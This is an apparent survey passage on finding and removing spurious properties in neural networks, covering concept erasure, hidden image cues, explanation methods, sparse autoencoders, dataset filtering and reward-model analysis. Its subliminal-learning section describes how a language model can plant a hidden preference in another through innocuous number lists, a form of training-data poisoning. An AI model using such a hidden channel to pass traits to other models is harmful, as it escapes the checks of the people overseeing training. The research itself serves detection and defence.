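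Kumar and colleagues confirmed this with networks trained on data in which the spurious property never varied. One network detected contradictions in sentence pairs, with negation as the property to remove. INLP reduced it to random guessing at every level of correlation they tried except zero. Stopping INLP early isn't safe either. In an artificial task where the property matched the label 80% of the time, they stopped when accuracy began to fall. Changing the property then moved the classifier's output by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before INLP.

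They recommend checking behaviour instead, by comparing the repaired classifier's accuracy on unusual combinations of label and property with that of a classifier known not to use the property. If the repaired classifier is 45% accurate and the other is 75% accurate, the spuriousness score is |1 − 45/75| = 0.4.

### Training against an adversary

Another approach is to train the network not to encode the property. In adversarial removal, a probe called the adversary learns to predict the property, while the network learns both to do its task and to make the adversary fail. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, applied this to networks that classified tweets. After training, they froze the network and trained a new probe, the attacker, with the same architecture as the adversary. In one case, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, no better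 than guessing, but the attacker reached 56.0% on the same data and 59.7% on new tweets.

| Task | Property | Attacker, ordinary training (%) | Attacker, adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Whether the tweet mentions a user | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Whether the tweet mentions a user | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Whether the tweet mentions a user | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

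The data were balanced, so guessing would give 50%. Even with ordinary training, then, the networks encoded properties that were uncorrelated with the label. "Race" here is estimated from the author's location and dialect. The adversary probably did worse than the attacker because it trained against a network that was still changing, whereas the attacker trained on the finished one. Larger adversaries and groups of adversaries helped, but none removed all the information about these properties.

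An attacker that did no better than chance wouldn't have ruled out reliance either. Kumar and colleagues proved for linear networks that two representations can give the adversary the same accuracy when only one depends on the property, and that training may favor the dependent one. In their experiment with sentence pairs, adversarial training made a classifier start using negation when it hadn't before. The network that combines background with resolution is an even clearer case, because it relies on the background but its final answer doesn't encode the background.

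### Equal averages

INLP and adversarial training both depend on what a particular probe happens to learn. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, gave a condition that involves no trained probe. A linear probe can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the property:

E[A | S = grass] = E[A | S = sand].

"Better" here means a lower average loss, for any loss that is convex in the probe's output, as standard losses are. Half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality, which implies that replacing each picture's activations with the average for its group can't increase a linear probe's average loss. If the group averages are equal, the probe then receives the same input for every picture, so it can't do better than a constant prediction.

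Their method, LEACE, makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change. Let δ be the difference between the two group averages, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. For a property with two values, the formula comes down to

h′ = h − δ × (δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

This moves both group averages to μ and removes only one direction. Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT with both INLP and LEACE. INLP removed 360 dimensions without fully erasing the property, while LEACE removed 17. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, whereas LEACE had only mild effects before layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. Some of the damage in the earlier INLP experiments therefore probably came from removing more than the property itself.

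They also applied LEACE at every layer of several language models. For one version of LLaMA, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions had no effect. This is good evidence that the model relies on parts of speech. For one version of Pythia, the loss rose from 0.64 to 3.57, which is worse than predicting words from their frequency alone (2.66). Losing grammatical categories shouldn't make a model worse than one that ignores context, so LEACE seems to have disrupted other things as well.

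The guarantee covers only linear probes because equal averages don't imply equal distributions. In the layer with r and c, the averages for green and beige pictures are already equal, so LEACE changes nothing there. The probe with two hidden units still recovers the background perfectly.

Erasure can also go wrong within a class. Suppose again that a layer holds the animal a and the background g, but now both are always 1 or −1 and they match in 90% of pictures. LEACE sets g to zero and replaces a with a − 0.8g:

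| Picture | Share of pictures | a after LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 45% | 0.2 |
| Cow on sand | 5% | 1.8 |
| Camel on sand | 45% | −0.2 |
| Camel on grass | 5% | −1.8 |

The average for pictures on grass is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1.8 = 0, and the average for pictures on sand is also 0, as the guarantee requires. But among cows alone, the number now separates grass from sand perfectly. A classifier that used only a has become more confident about cows on sand than about cows on grass. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes this global guarantee from one that holds separately within each class. Erasure that meets the within-class guarantee would delete g here and leave a unchanged.

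Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from BERT's activations in a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the typical gap between the shares of men and women correctly classified within a profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they refitted the classifier on the erased activations, the gap rose to 0.158. LEACE doesn't prevent this, because it equalises the average activations for men and women overall, not within each profession.

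### Erasure against nonlinear probes

Every probe will fail only if the erased activations are fully independent of the property. Setting them all to zero would achieve this but would also remove the useful information, so the difficulty is keeping that information. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls the problem largely open.

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) presents a method that gradually removes the nonlinear dependence between a representation and a concept, and tracks how much task performance is lost. The method kept more performance than earlier methods for the same amount of erasure, and it worked better on the activations of more capable models. These experimental results apply to the probes and datasets tested.

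In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an encoder to turn the activations X into an erased version Z, and a decoder to reconstruct X from Z and the true value of the property. The training loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty for dependence between Z and the property. They prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and Z is independent of the property, then no probe can recover the property from Z, and Z keeps as much information about X as any version independent of the property could.

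The protection against nonlinear probes follows directly from the assumption of independence. The theorem's contribution is to show that nothing else has been lost. Simai and colleagues say that training on finite data may not satisfy either condition, and they check their results with dependence tests and nonlinear probes on held-out data. The developer again has to decide how much to conclude from a failed probe.

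The theorem also assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the property. This is false in data where the background is spuriously correlated with the animal, because anyone who can read the animal from the erased activations can also guess the background better than chance. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that erasure and preservation cannot both be perfect in this case. In their simulations, small departures from independence did little harm, but a 90% match between animal and background is a large departure. A developer could instead erase the background within each class or collect data in which animal and background are independent.

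Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear probe without damaging the rest of the activations, unless the developer knows in detail how the data arose. They reason that a layer could in principle hold the property in encrypted form, in which case erasing it would probably be at least as hard as breaking the encryption. Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce real encryption, but a milder version of the problem arises whenever a later layer can decode something that the developer's probe cannot.

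## Properties that people cannot recognise or name

A developer who edits a background, counts a word or trains a probe has already thought of the property she is testing. She can test more properties, but only ones that somebody can describe. Networks also learn from properties that people can't see in a picture even when they know what to look for, and from properties that nobody has a word for.

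### Blank corners

Some of the clearest evidence comes from pieces of photographs that look blank. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) describes an experiment that Dhar and Shamir published in 2021. They cut a 20 × 20 pixel square of plain background from the corner of every picture in a dataset, then trained and tested a network on these squares alone. In Yale Faces B, a collection of portraits, the network identified the right person about 87.8% of the time, compared with 3.57% for guessing. In Kvasir, a set of endoscopy images, it was right 30.75% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

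Erukude and colleagues think the squares carry traces of how the pictures were taken, but they leave finding the exact source to future work, so the property that predicts the person has no name yet. A network given whole portraits may still not use the corners, but high accuracy on Yale Faces B is poor evidence that it recognises faces.

Many pictures have no blank area to cut out. For these, Erukude and colleagues propose filtering the whole picture, for example with a wavelet transform, which splits it into coarse and fine detail. They then retrain the network and take stable or rising accuracy as a sign of bias from the imaging process. Accuracy fell from 59% to 50% on Imagenette, a collection of varied web photographs, but rose from 70% to 80% on a small set of Yale portraits and stayed at 100% on COIL-20, a set of objects photographed on a turntable.

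The evidence for this test is thin. The Yale set has 165 pictures, and 15% were used for testing, so the ten-point rise amounts to two or three pictures. COIL-20 was already at 100% and couldn't rise. Erukude and colleagues also warn that a dataset may be biased even if their method finds nothing.

### Race in X-rays

Radiologists generally believe that they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from such images. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a network gives a higher score to a random patient from a given racial group than to a random patient outside it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

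The table shows how well different kinds of information identified Black patients.

| Information available to the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, same dataset as in training | 0.94–0.99 |
| Chest X-ray, different dataset | 0.96–0.98 |
| Body-mass index | 0.52–0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.57–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Chest X-ray, after training on data with equal rates of disease | 0.75 |

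Gichoya and colleagues also tried to locate the information in the picture. In most cases, a ninth of the X-ray worked almost as well as the whole. The network still did better than chance when they shrank the picture to 4 × 4 pixels. When they filtered out everything but fine detail, it continued to do well on pictures that the radiologists on the team couldn't recognise as X-rays. The team could not isolate any feature that accounted for the result.

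They conclude that the networks don't get race from a proxy such as disease. The last row of the table makes this less certain, since the AUC dropped to 0.75 when disease rates were equal. However, balancing the rates may also have left less training data, which would itself lower the AUC. They also acknowledge that many known features together could explain part of the result even if none does so alone.

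A later study of heart ultrasound videos supports the proxy explanation, at least for that kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately but were much worse at race, and that their race predictions didn't carry over well to another institution. The experiments suggested that the networks were predicting known confounders and inferring race from those. Properties that are hard for people to read also occur in data other than images. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, report that models can learn a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

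Race is in one respect an easier case than the blank corners, because hospital records often contain it. A developer can therefore test whether a diagnostic model's errors differ by race, even though she can't see race in the images. The same was true of the scanner field strengths that Won and colleagues used. Gichoya and colleagues recommend including self-reported race in medical datasets for this reason. They showed that the images contain information about race that a network can learn, but not that any diagnostic network relies on it.

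### Numbers that carry a preference

Sometimes the property is spread over a whole dataset and nobody could find it by reading the examples one at a time. Cloud and colleagues reported an effect of this kind, subliminal learning, in which one language model passes a trait to another through data that seems to have nothing to do with it. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment as follows:

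1. They told a model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, such as pandas.
2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of random numbers and discarded every answer that wasn't a correctly formatted list.
3. They trained a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without telling it anything about pandas.
4. They asked the student to name its favourite animal.

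A second student, the control, was trained on numbers from a teacher with no special instruction. For several animals, including the panda, the first student named the target more often than the control did. The effect was sometimes far larger for politicians. One student gave Donald Trump as its answer about 78% of the time, compared with 0.06% for its control. But a few students named their target animal less often than the control did, and a model called Ministral showed almost no effect.

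To find the signal, van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple probe to tell the panda teacher's lists from the ordinary ones. Its AUC was 0.53, and they conclude that the two sets aren't meaningfully separable. The probe can barely classify a single list, but the full sets may still differ detectably. If the probe's scores are roughly normally distributed, an AUC of 0.53 means that the average scores of the two sets differ by about 0.11 standard deviations. With 10,000 lists from each teacher, the standard error of that difference is √(2/10,000), or about 0.014 standard deviations. The difference would then be more than seven standard errors, unless the 0.53 was a chance result.

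Other work suggests that much of the signal lies in how often each number occurs. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced every number in a teacher's lists with one drawn at random, weighted by how often it appeared among that teacher's first numbers. This destroys any pattern in the order, yet the new lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in small language models. A developer could therefore detect a difference by counting numbers if she also had lists from the same teacher without the trait, but she couldn't tell from the counts that the trait involved dogs.

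The same data can also affect some models much more than others. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a million number lists written by a Qwen model that had been told to love cats. After training on these lists, another copy of the Qwen model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama model, from a different developer, did so in only a few percent. Someone who tested the data only on the Llama model could easily have concluded that the data were nearly harmless.

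It is disputed how much subliminal learning matters in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trace it to a cheap method of training called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Instead of changing a large matrix of weights W₀ directly, LoRA adds the product of two narrow ones:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

Here α is a scaling factor and r, the rank, is the number of columns in B and rows in A. For a matrix of 1,000 × 1,000 weights, a rank of 8 means training 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The best rank was 8 for a preference for cats and 64 for a preference for eagles. van der Weijden and colleagues used rank 8 throughout, which may partly explain why some of their traits didn't transfer.

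The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that a chat model receives before the user's question. One student, trained at rank 32 with Qwen's usual system prompt, mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers under that prompt, but in only 12.9% without it. Nief and colleagues see this as a sign that the effect is fragile. It also matters to anyone checking a model, because a test without the training prompt would have missed most of the preference. The researchers couldn't test whether the same explanation holds for the OpenAI models in the original experiments, because OpenAI doesn't publish how it fine-tunes them.

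### Asking for an explanation

A developer who can't list the properties might instead try to find out what the network used and look for anything odd. Researchers have built many explanation methods for this purpose. The most common kind, feature attribution, scores every pixel by its influence on the output and displays the scores as a heatmap.

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether such methods reveal a property that the user doesn't already suspect. They used X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in a single class of training pictures. To confirm that a network relied on the planted signal, they added it to pictures that the network had put in other classes. They called a network spurious if more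 than 85% of these pictures moved to the class that carried the signal in training, and normal if fewer than 10% did for every signal and class.

The study then compared four kinds of heatmap and two other methods, concept activation and training-point ranking. Concept activation measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept, such as "hospital tag", but the user has to choose the concept and collect pictures of it. Training-point ranking finds the training pictures that most affected the network's performance on a given picture.

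When the tag was present, the heatmaps usually highlighted it. On the hand X-rays, their similarity to a heatmap that showed only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81, on a scale where 1 means identical. But the heatmaps of normal networks, which didn't rely on the tag, also partly highlighted it, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61. No method dealt reliably with the blurred background. A user who looked only at pictures without the tag had no reason to suspect it. Concept activation helped only if she thought to test "hospital tag" as a concept. Testing for the bones that a radiologist would examine gave similar results for spurious and normal networks.

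Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend dog classifiers for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only some of the participants about possible spurious signals. The table gives the participants' median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
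|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People rejected the spurious model only when they had both a warning and the concept scores. Without a warning, a heatmap lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, so it helped somewhat, but a 3 is hardly a rejection. With training-point ranking, normal models also got a 3, which suggests that this method made people doubtful in general.

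### Information that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object that Adebayo and colleagues' scores are hard to interpret and compare. Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity differently for heatmaps and for concept scores, so their results can't show which method did better. Cardozo and colleagues also showed that the scores may not distinguish a perfect explanation from a worthless one. They made an ideal heatmap that marked the planted stripe and another of random noise. On the measure of how well a heatmap shows a known signal, the ideal heatmap scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965.

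One proposed method, the explainer divergence score, replaces the user with a classifier. Researchers train 100 spurious networks and 100 normal ones, generate explanations from 70 of each, and train the classifier to tell which kind of network an explanation came from. The score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the other 60 networks. A score of 0.5 means the classifier found no usable information. An ideal heatmap scored 0.82 and noise scored 0.51.

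With this method, Cardozo and colleagues found that real explanations often contain a lot of information about whether a network relies on the planted signal, but in a form that people often can't see. Some of the earlier results fit this. On hand X-rays without a tag, three of the four kinds of heatmap had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 between spurious and normal networks, which is weak by Adebayo and colleagues' rule of thumb. So the heatmaps differed, but a person who had only one network to examine wouldn't know what the difference meant.

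However, the classifier learned from 140 networks already labelled spurious or normal, and the spurious ones all relied on the same planted signal as the spurious networks in the test. A developer would already have to know the signal to produce such a collection.

### Why attributions can mislead

Some limits of heatmaps are mathematical. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study methods that satisfy two conditions, including the widely used SHAP and Integrated Gradients. One condition, completeness, requires the scores of all the features to add up to the difference between the model's output on this input and its average output on some baseline, such as a black picture:

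Σⱼ Φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)].

The other, linearity, is that if a model just adds up separate contributions from its features, each feature's score depends only on its own contribution.

Suppose two models give a probability of "cow" that depends only on a picture's brightness, which ranges from 0 for black to 1 for white. The picture has brightness 0.5, and the baseline is black.

| Brightness | Model A | Model B |
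|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 (the picture) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

By completeness, the score for brightness must be 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 in both cases. But model A's output does not depend on brightness, while a slight change in brightness moves model B's output from 0.2 to 0.8. A developer who took a score of zero to mean "not used" would be wrong about model B.

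Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if the possible models include enough piecewise linear functions, as neural networks of reasonable size do, then no rule based on these scores can do better than guessing in the worst case at telling whether a model is sensitive to a feature near a given input. The theorem assumes that the developer knows nothing else about the model, and real training doesn't produce arbitrary functions. But Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures on average, in theory for polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets.

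The proposed alternative is to run the model many times while changing the feature, as in the earlier tests with edited pictures. This again requires the developer to know what to change. She could change single pixels without naming anything, but a property like resolution involves all the pixels at once.

Another problem arises when two features always occur together. If background and resolution coincide in every training picture, one network may rely on the background and another on the resolution, with equal accuracy. A ranking of features that is faithful to each network must then differ between them, so a developer who retrains her network may get a different explanation even though neither the data nor the accuracy has changed. The ranking can stay stable only by declaring the two features tied, which leaves it incomplete. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a general version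 of this conflict between faithfulness, stability and completeness.

### More features than neurons

A developer could try to list everything that a layer of the network represents, instead of explaining one answer at a time. One way is to check which pictures activate each neuron, but this works badly if the network stores more features than it has neurons, a situation researchers call superposition.

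Two neurons, for instance, can store three features if each feature is a direction in the plane, with 120 degrees between them:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 1 | 0 |
| Grass | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Tag | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer reads a feature by multiplying the two activations by that feature's row, adding the results and replacing a negative sum with zero. If only grass is present, the sums are 1 for grass and −0.5 for each of the other two features, which become zero. If a cow and grass are both present, their features interfere, and each reads 0.5 instead of 1. The arrangement therefore works best when few features are present at once. Neither neuron stands for a single feature, and someone trying to label them individually would find that neuron 1 responds to all three.

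Larger layers have much more room. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, two random directions typically overlap by only about 1/√1,000, or 0.03, so the layer can hold far more than 1,000 features with little interference.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate these features again. It turns the activations h into a longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and then reconstructs h from z. If each of the units in z has a direction of length 1, and D is the matrix of these directions, training minimises

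|h − Dz|² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ, with every zᵢ ≥ 0.

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises activity, so the autoencoder tends to reconstruct each picture from a few active units. Someone then names each unit after looking at the pictures that activate it most. Language models can also do this.

This can turn an unreadable layer into a list of recognisable features, but the units may not match the properties a developer cares about. Suppose a layer represents cow, camel, grass and sand as four perpendicular directions of length 1, and every picture has one animal and one background. With one unit for each property, a cow on grass activates two units at 1, for a penalty of 2λ. With one unit for each combination, it activates only a "cow on grass" unit at √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both solutions need four units, so for small λ the combinations give a lower training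 loss. A developer who looked for a "grass" unit wouldn't find one, even though the layer represents grass.

The same preference can hide a property that people can't see. If every cow picture came from the better camera, a single unit could respond to both the cow and the traces of high resolution. The pictures that activate it would all show cows, so people would name it "cow".

The autoencoder gives some properties no unit. If a property contributes a component of length a in its own direction, leaving it out adds a² to the reconstruction error. The best activity for a unit dedicated to it is a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.2, the autoencoder drops any such component shorter than 0.1. A later layer could still multiply a component of length 0.05 by a large weight and base its answer on it. The developer can look for such cases by putting the reconstruction Dz back into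 the network and checking whether the network's outputs change. If they do, she knows only that something is missing.

The list of features can also differ between runs on the same network. Suppose a layer represents the direction a cow is facing as a point on a circle, with all directions equally common. One run might produce four units that represent left, right, towards the camera and away from it. Rotating all four by 45 degrees gives exactly the same loss, so another run with a different random start might produce units for the diagonals instead. "Facing left" would then be a feature in only one of the lists.

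### Features that people did find

People can still find spurious properties when shown the right pictures. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues searched all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. For each class, they took a network's last activations before the output, weighted them by their effect on that class, and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the training pictures varied most. They kept the ten components that looked most capable of triggering the class by themselves.

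For each component, a person then looked at the five training pictures that activated it most, heatmaps, and an artificial picture generated to activate it. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 230 classes remained. For example, bird feeders counted as evidence for "hummingbird", graffiti for "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves for "koala".

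Neuhaus and colleagues confirmed these examples with real photographs that showed the feature but not the object. Four networks all classified bird feeders without birds as hummingbirds. An earlier search had missed all three features, even though it used looser criteria and reported 630 spurious features in 357 classes. Neither number is therefore a good estimate of how many spurious features there are.

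The method succeeds where Adebayo and colleagues' participants struggled, partly because it selects the pictures people see. A person who sees five hummingbird photographs with a feeder in every one will notice the feeder without being warned about it. The method would probably have revealed the hospital tag in the same way. It is less certain to reveal a blurred background, and a person would not notice that five hummingbird photographs came from the same good camera.

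The search also favours visible features by design. Ordinary networks respond to tiny pixel changes that look like noise to people, so a picture generated to activate one of their components usually looks meaningless. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore used a network trained to resist such changes, and asked the labellers to mark a component only if its generated picture mainly showed an object that didn't belong to the class. Most of the features they found also affected ordinary networks. But the search could not have found a feature that looks like noise and is used only by ordinary networks.

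Knowing the features made a repair possible. Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 photographs for each of 100 features, none showing the object that defines the class, and measured how well a network's confidence distinguished these photographs from real pictures of the class. The average AUC for the network they had searched was 0.630. Removing the positive contributions of the labelled components raised it to 0.763 and lowered ordinary accuracy only from 57.4% to 56.8%. For a much more accurate network, the same repair raised the AUC from 0.919 to 0.925.

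## Using other neural networks as checkers

The network that identified people from blank corners of their portraits was in effect a checker, because its accuracy showed that something in the background predicted the answer. A neural network is useful for checking another network or a dataset mainly because it can find properties that nobody has listed and respond to patterns that people miss. A language model can also read every example in a dataset too large for a person to read through.

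Like any other check, a neural network used as a checker covers only one class of properties. That class depends on the checker's architecture and training, so the developer usually can't specify it.

### Removing the easy examples

Adversarial filtering takes a labelled dataset and returns a smaller one. In outline, the developer:

1. trains a model on part of the dataset;
2. has it predict the labels of the rest;
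3. discards examples that it finds easy;
4. repeats this with other parts until the model does little better than guessing.

One method removes the examples that even a modest model finds easy, on the assumption that they probably contain a spurious cue. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pictures, half of cows and half of camels, and the background matches the animal (grass for cows, sand for camels) in 90% of them. A filter model that uses only the background classifies 900 correctly. If the developer discards all 900, the remaining 100 show only cows on sand and camels on grass, so the background now predicts the animal perfectly in reverse. To make background and animal independent, she has to keep 100 of the easy pictures, split evenly between cows and camels. That leaves her with 200 pictures, and the procedure hasn't identified the background as the problem.

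The filter also can't distinguish spurious properties from essential ones. A network that recognises cows by their shape easily classifies every clear picture of a cow, so a filter based on it would discard those pictures too. Schwartz and Stanovsky point out that if filtering continues until a fully capable model can't solve the remaining examples, those examples contain no statistical signal the model could use, so it can't learn the task from them either.

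In practice, the filters were much weaker than that, and later models overtook them. The table gives scores on six language datasets that Schwartz and Stanovsky list as products of this or similar filtering. For each dataset, the first score is from around its release, and the second is from a larger model, usually within a year or two.

| Dataset | First score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| SWAG | 59% | 86% |
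| HellaSwag | 47% | 93% |
| ReCoRD | 47% | 94% |
| DROP (F1 score) | 47 | 88 |
| αNLI | 69% | 92% |
| WinoGrande | 79% | 90% |

These results date from 2022 or earlier. Schwartz and Stanovsky call the pattern an arms race, in which dataset builders filter with the models they have, developers train larger models that solve the filtered dataset, and the builders start again with a stronger filter.

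A filter can remove only the correlations its own model can use, so a stronger filter finds subtler ones. In the dataset where background and resolution jointly determine the animal, a linear filter does no better than guessing, so it finds no easy pictures and removes nothing, while a filter with a hidden layer can get every picture right. At best, therefore, a filtered dataset is free of the spurious correlations that models no more capable than the filter could use.

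### Models that disagree

Filtering is useless if every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, because the background makes all the pictures easy and there are no exceptions to keep. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses this case to introduce a method called DivDis, which needs a second, unlabelled set of pictures in which the correlation between animal and background is weaker.

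DivDis trains one network with two or more output layers, called heads, on top of shared layers. Each head learns to predict the labels of the training pictures. At the same time, training pushes the heads' answers on the unlabelled pictures towards statistical independence. With f_i as the answer of head i, the loss is

Σᵢ L(f_i) + λ₁ Σ I(f_i; f_j) + λ₂ Σᵢ R(f_i),

where the middle sum runs over pairs of different heads. L is the ordinary training loss, I is the mutual information between two heads' answers, and R discourages a head from giving all the unlabelled pictures the same answer. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each part.

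If this works, one head classifies by animal and the other by background. The developer then looks at the unlabelled pictures on which the two heads disagree most. She only needs to label one picture of a cow on sand to know which head to keep.

Lee and colleagues train the heads to give independent answers because two heads can disagree while using the same property. For example, a head that always gave the opposite of the other head's answer would disagree with it on every unlabelled picture. If both answers are equally common, the mutual information between two such heads is ln 2, the same as for two identical heads, so the loss penalises both cases.

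They tested DivDis on pictures of birds pasted onto land or water, where each type of bird always appeared on the same background in training. Worst-group accuracy was 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary pair of networks. Picking the better network of the ordinary pair raised this to just 36.0%, so the gain came from training the heads to differ. In another test, each picture joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, and the digit always matched the vehicle. Heatmaps for the two heads highlighted different halves of the same picture. A person could see from the heatmaps, without labelling any new data, that the dataset was ambiguous.

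The results were weaker on celebrity photographs with an imperfect correlation, where DivDis reached 55.0% accuracy in the worst group. A rival method reached 81.1% when researchers tuned its settings with group labels, but only 40.6% when they tuned them for average accuracy.

Disagreement between heads shows that more than one rule fits the labels. Agreement is much weaker evidence that only one rule fits, because the unlabelled pictures may contain the same correlation as the training set. If the cows in both sets come from the better camera, a head that uses resolution and a head that uses the animal's shape will give the same answers on both sets.

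*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) showed how much such methods depend on the unlabelled pictures. It compared DivDis with D-BAT, a similar method from *Agree to Disagree* (2022) that trains its models one after another and rewards each new one for contradicting the earlier ones. Let r be the share of unlabelled pictures in which the background indicates the right animal, and suppose the first model uses only the background.

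If r = 0, every unlabelled cow is on sand and every camel on grass, so a model that uses the animal contradicts the first model on every picture. D-BAT rewards this disagreement, but DivDis penalises it because opposite answers have the highest possible mutual information. If r = 1/2, animal and background are independent, so DivDis favours the model that uses the animal. D-BAT instead favours a model that always gives the opposite of the background-based answer, and so is right only half the time.

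Benoit and colleagues proved this for a simple task with two features and found the same pattern in the pictures of digits and vehicles. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points as r moved away from a method's best value. A developer looking for an unknown spurious property can't measure r directly, so she can't easily tell which method to use.

The choice of network mattered too. The second-best combination of architecture and pretraining was 10 to 20 points worse than the best, and the best one differed between datasets. Training more models didn't close the gap. With one such combination, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy on the bird pictures was 57.1% with either two or five models.

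A tiny example shows why more models may not help. Suppose that the only unlabelled pictures are a cow on sand and a camel on grass:

| Model | Cow on sand | Camel on grass | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Camel | Cow | 0 of 2 |
| 2 | Cow | Cow | 1 of 2 |
| 3 | Camel | Camel | 1 of 2 |

Benoit and colleagues proved that for N unlabelled pictures, there are always 2N − 1 models of which any two agree on at most half the pictures and none is right on more than half. With two pictures, for example, there are three models that each get at least one picture wrong, and no two of them agree on both. Training may not produce such a set, but asking for diversity doesn't rule it out. The method works only if the network already tends to learn the right kind of rule.

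*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a version that needs no separate unlabelled set. But if the correlation is perfect, any method that compares answers only on the training pictures would fail, because the right rule and the spurious one always give the same answers there.

### Labels from a language model

After disagreement training, the developer still has to work out which property each head uses. A language model can name properties, as GPT-4o did in UNMASK, and can also label every example with them.

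*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) used this method to examine a reward model, a network that scores a chatbot's responses. A reward model learns from people's choices between two responses, and developers then train the chatbot to get high scores. The dataset contained 160,800 pairs of responses, collected to make chatbots helpful and harmless. GPT-4-Turbo recorded which of 19 features each text had. Two were target features, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17 were "spoiler" features, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, that the reward model might have learned to reward by accident.

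They then fitted a regression of the reward model's score r(t) for a text t on these labels:

r(t) = α + Σ β_τ t(τ) + ε.

Here t(τ) is 1 if the text has feature τ and 0 otherwise, α is a constant that can differ between prompts, and ε is the error. The coefficient β_τ, called the feature's imprint, is how many points the score rises when the feature is present and the other listed features stay the same.

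The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in an earlier version of the reward model, trained only on other data, to 2.09 after training on this dataset. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, on a scale that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. Training moved the scores towards the targets but did not eliminate the reward for eloquence. Since a regression shows only an association, Revel and colleagues also rewrote some of the texts. Making them sound more positive often moved the reward model further from people's preferences, which is more direct evidence that it relied on tone.

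The method can miss a spoiler that isn't on the list, or attribute its effect to a listed feature that often occurs with it. The labels can also be wrong. If there were only one feature and half the texts had it, random errors in a fifth of the labels would reduce the measured imprint to 60% of its real size. Systematic errors are more misleading. If GPT-4-Turbo tended to label long responses as eloquent, a reward for length would look like a reward for eloquence.

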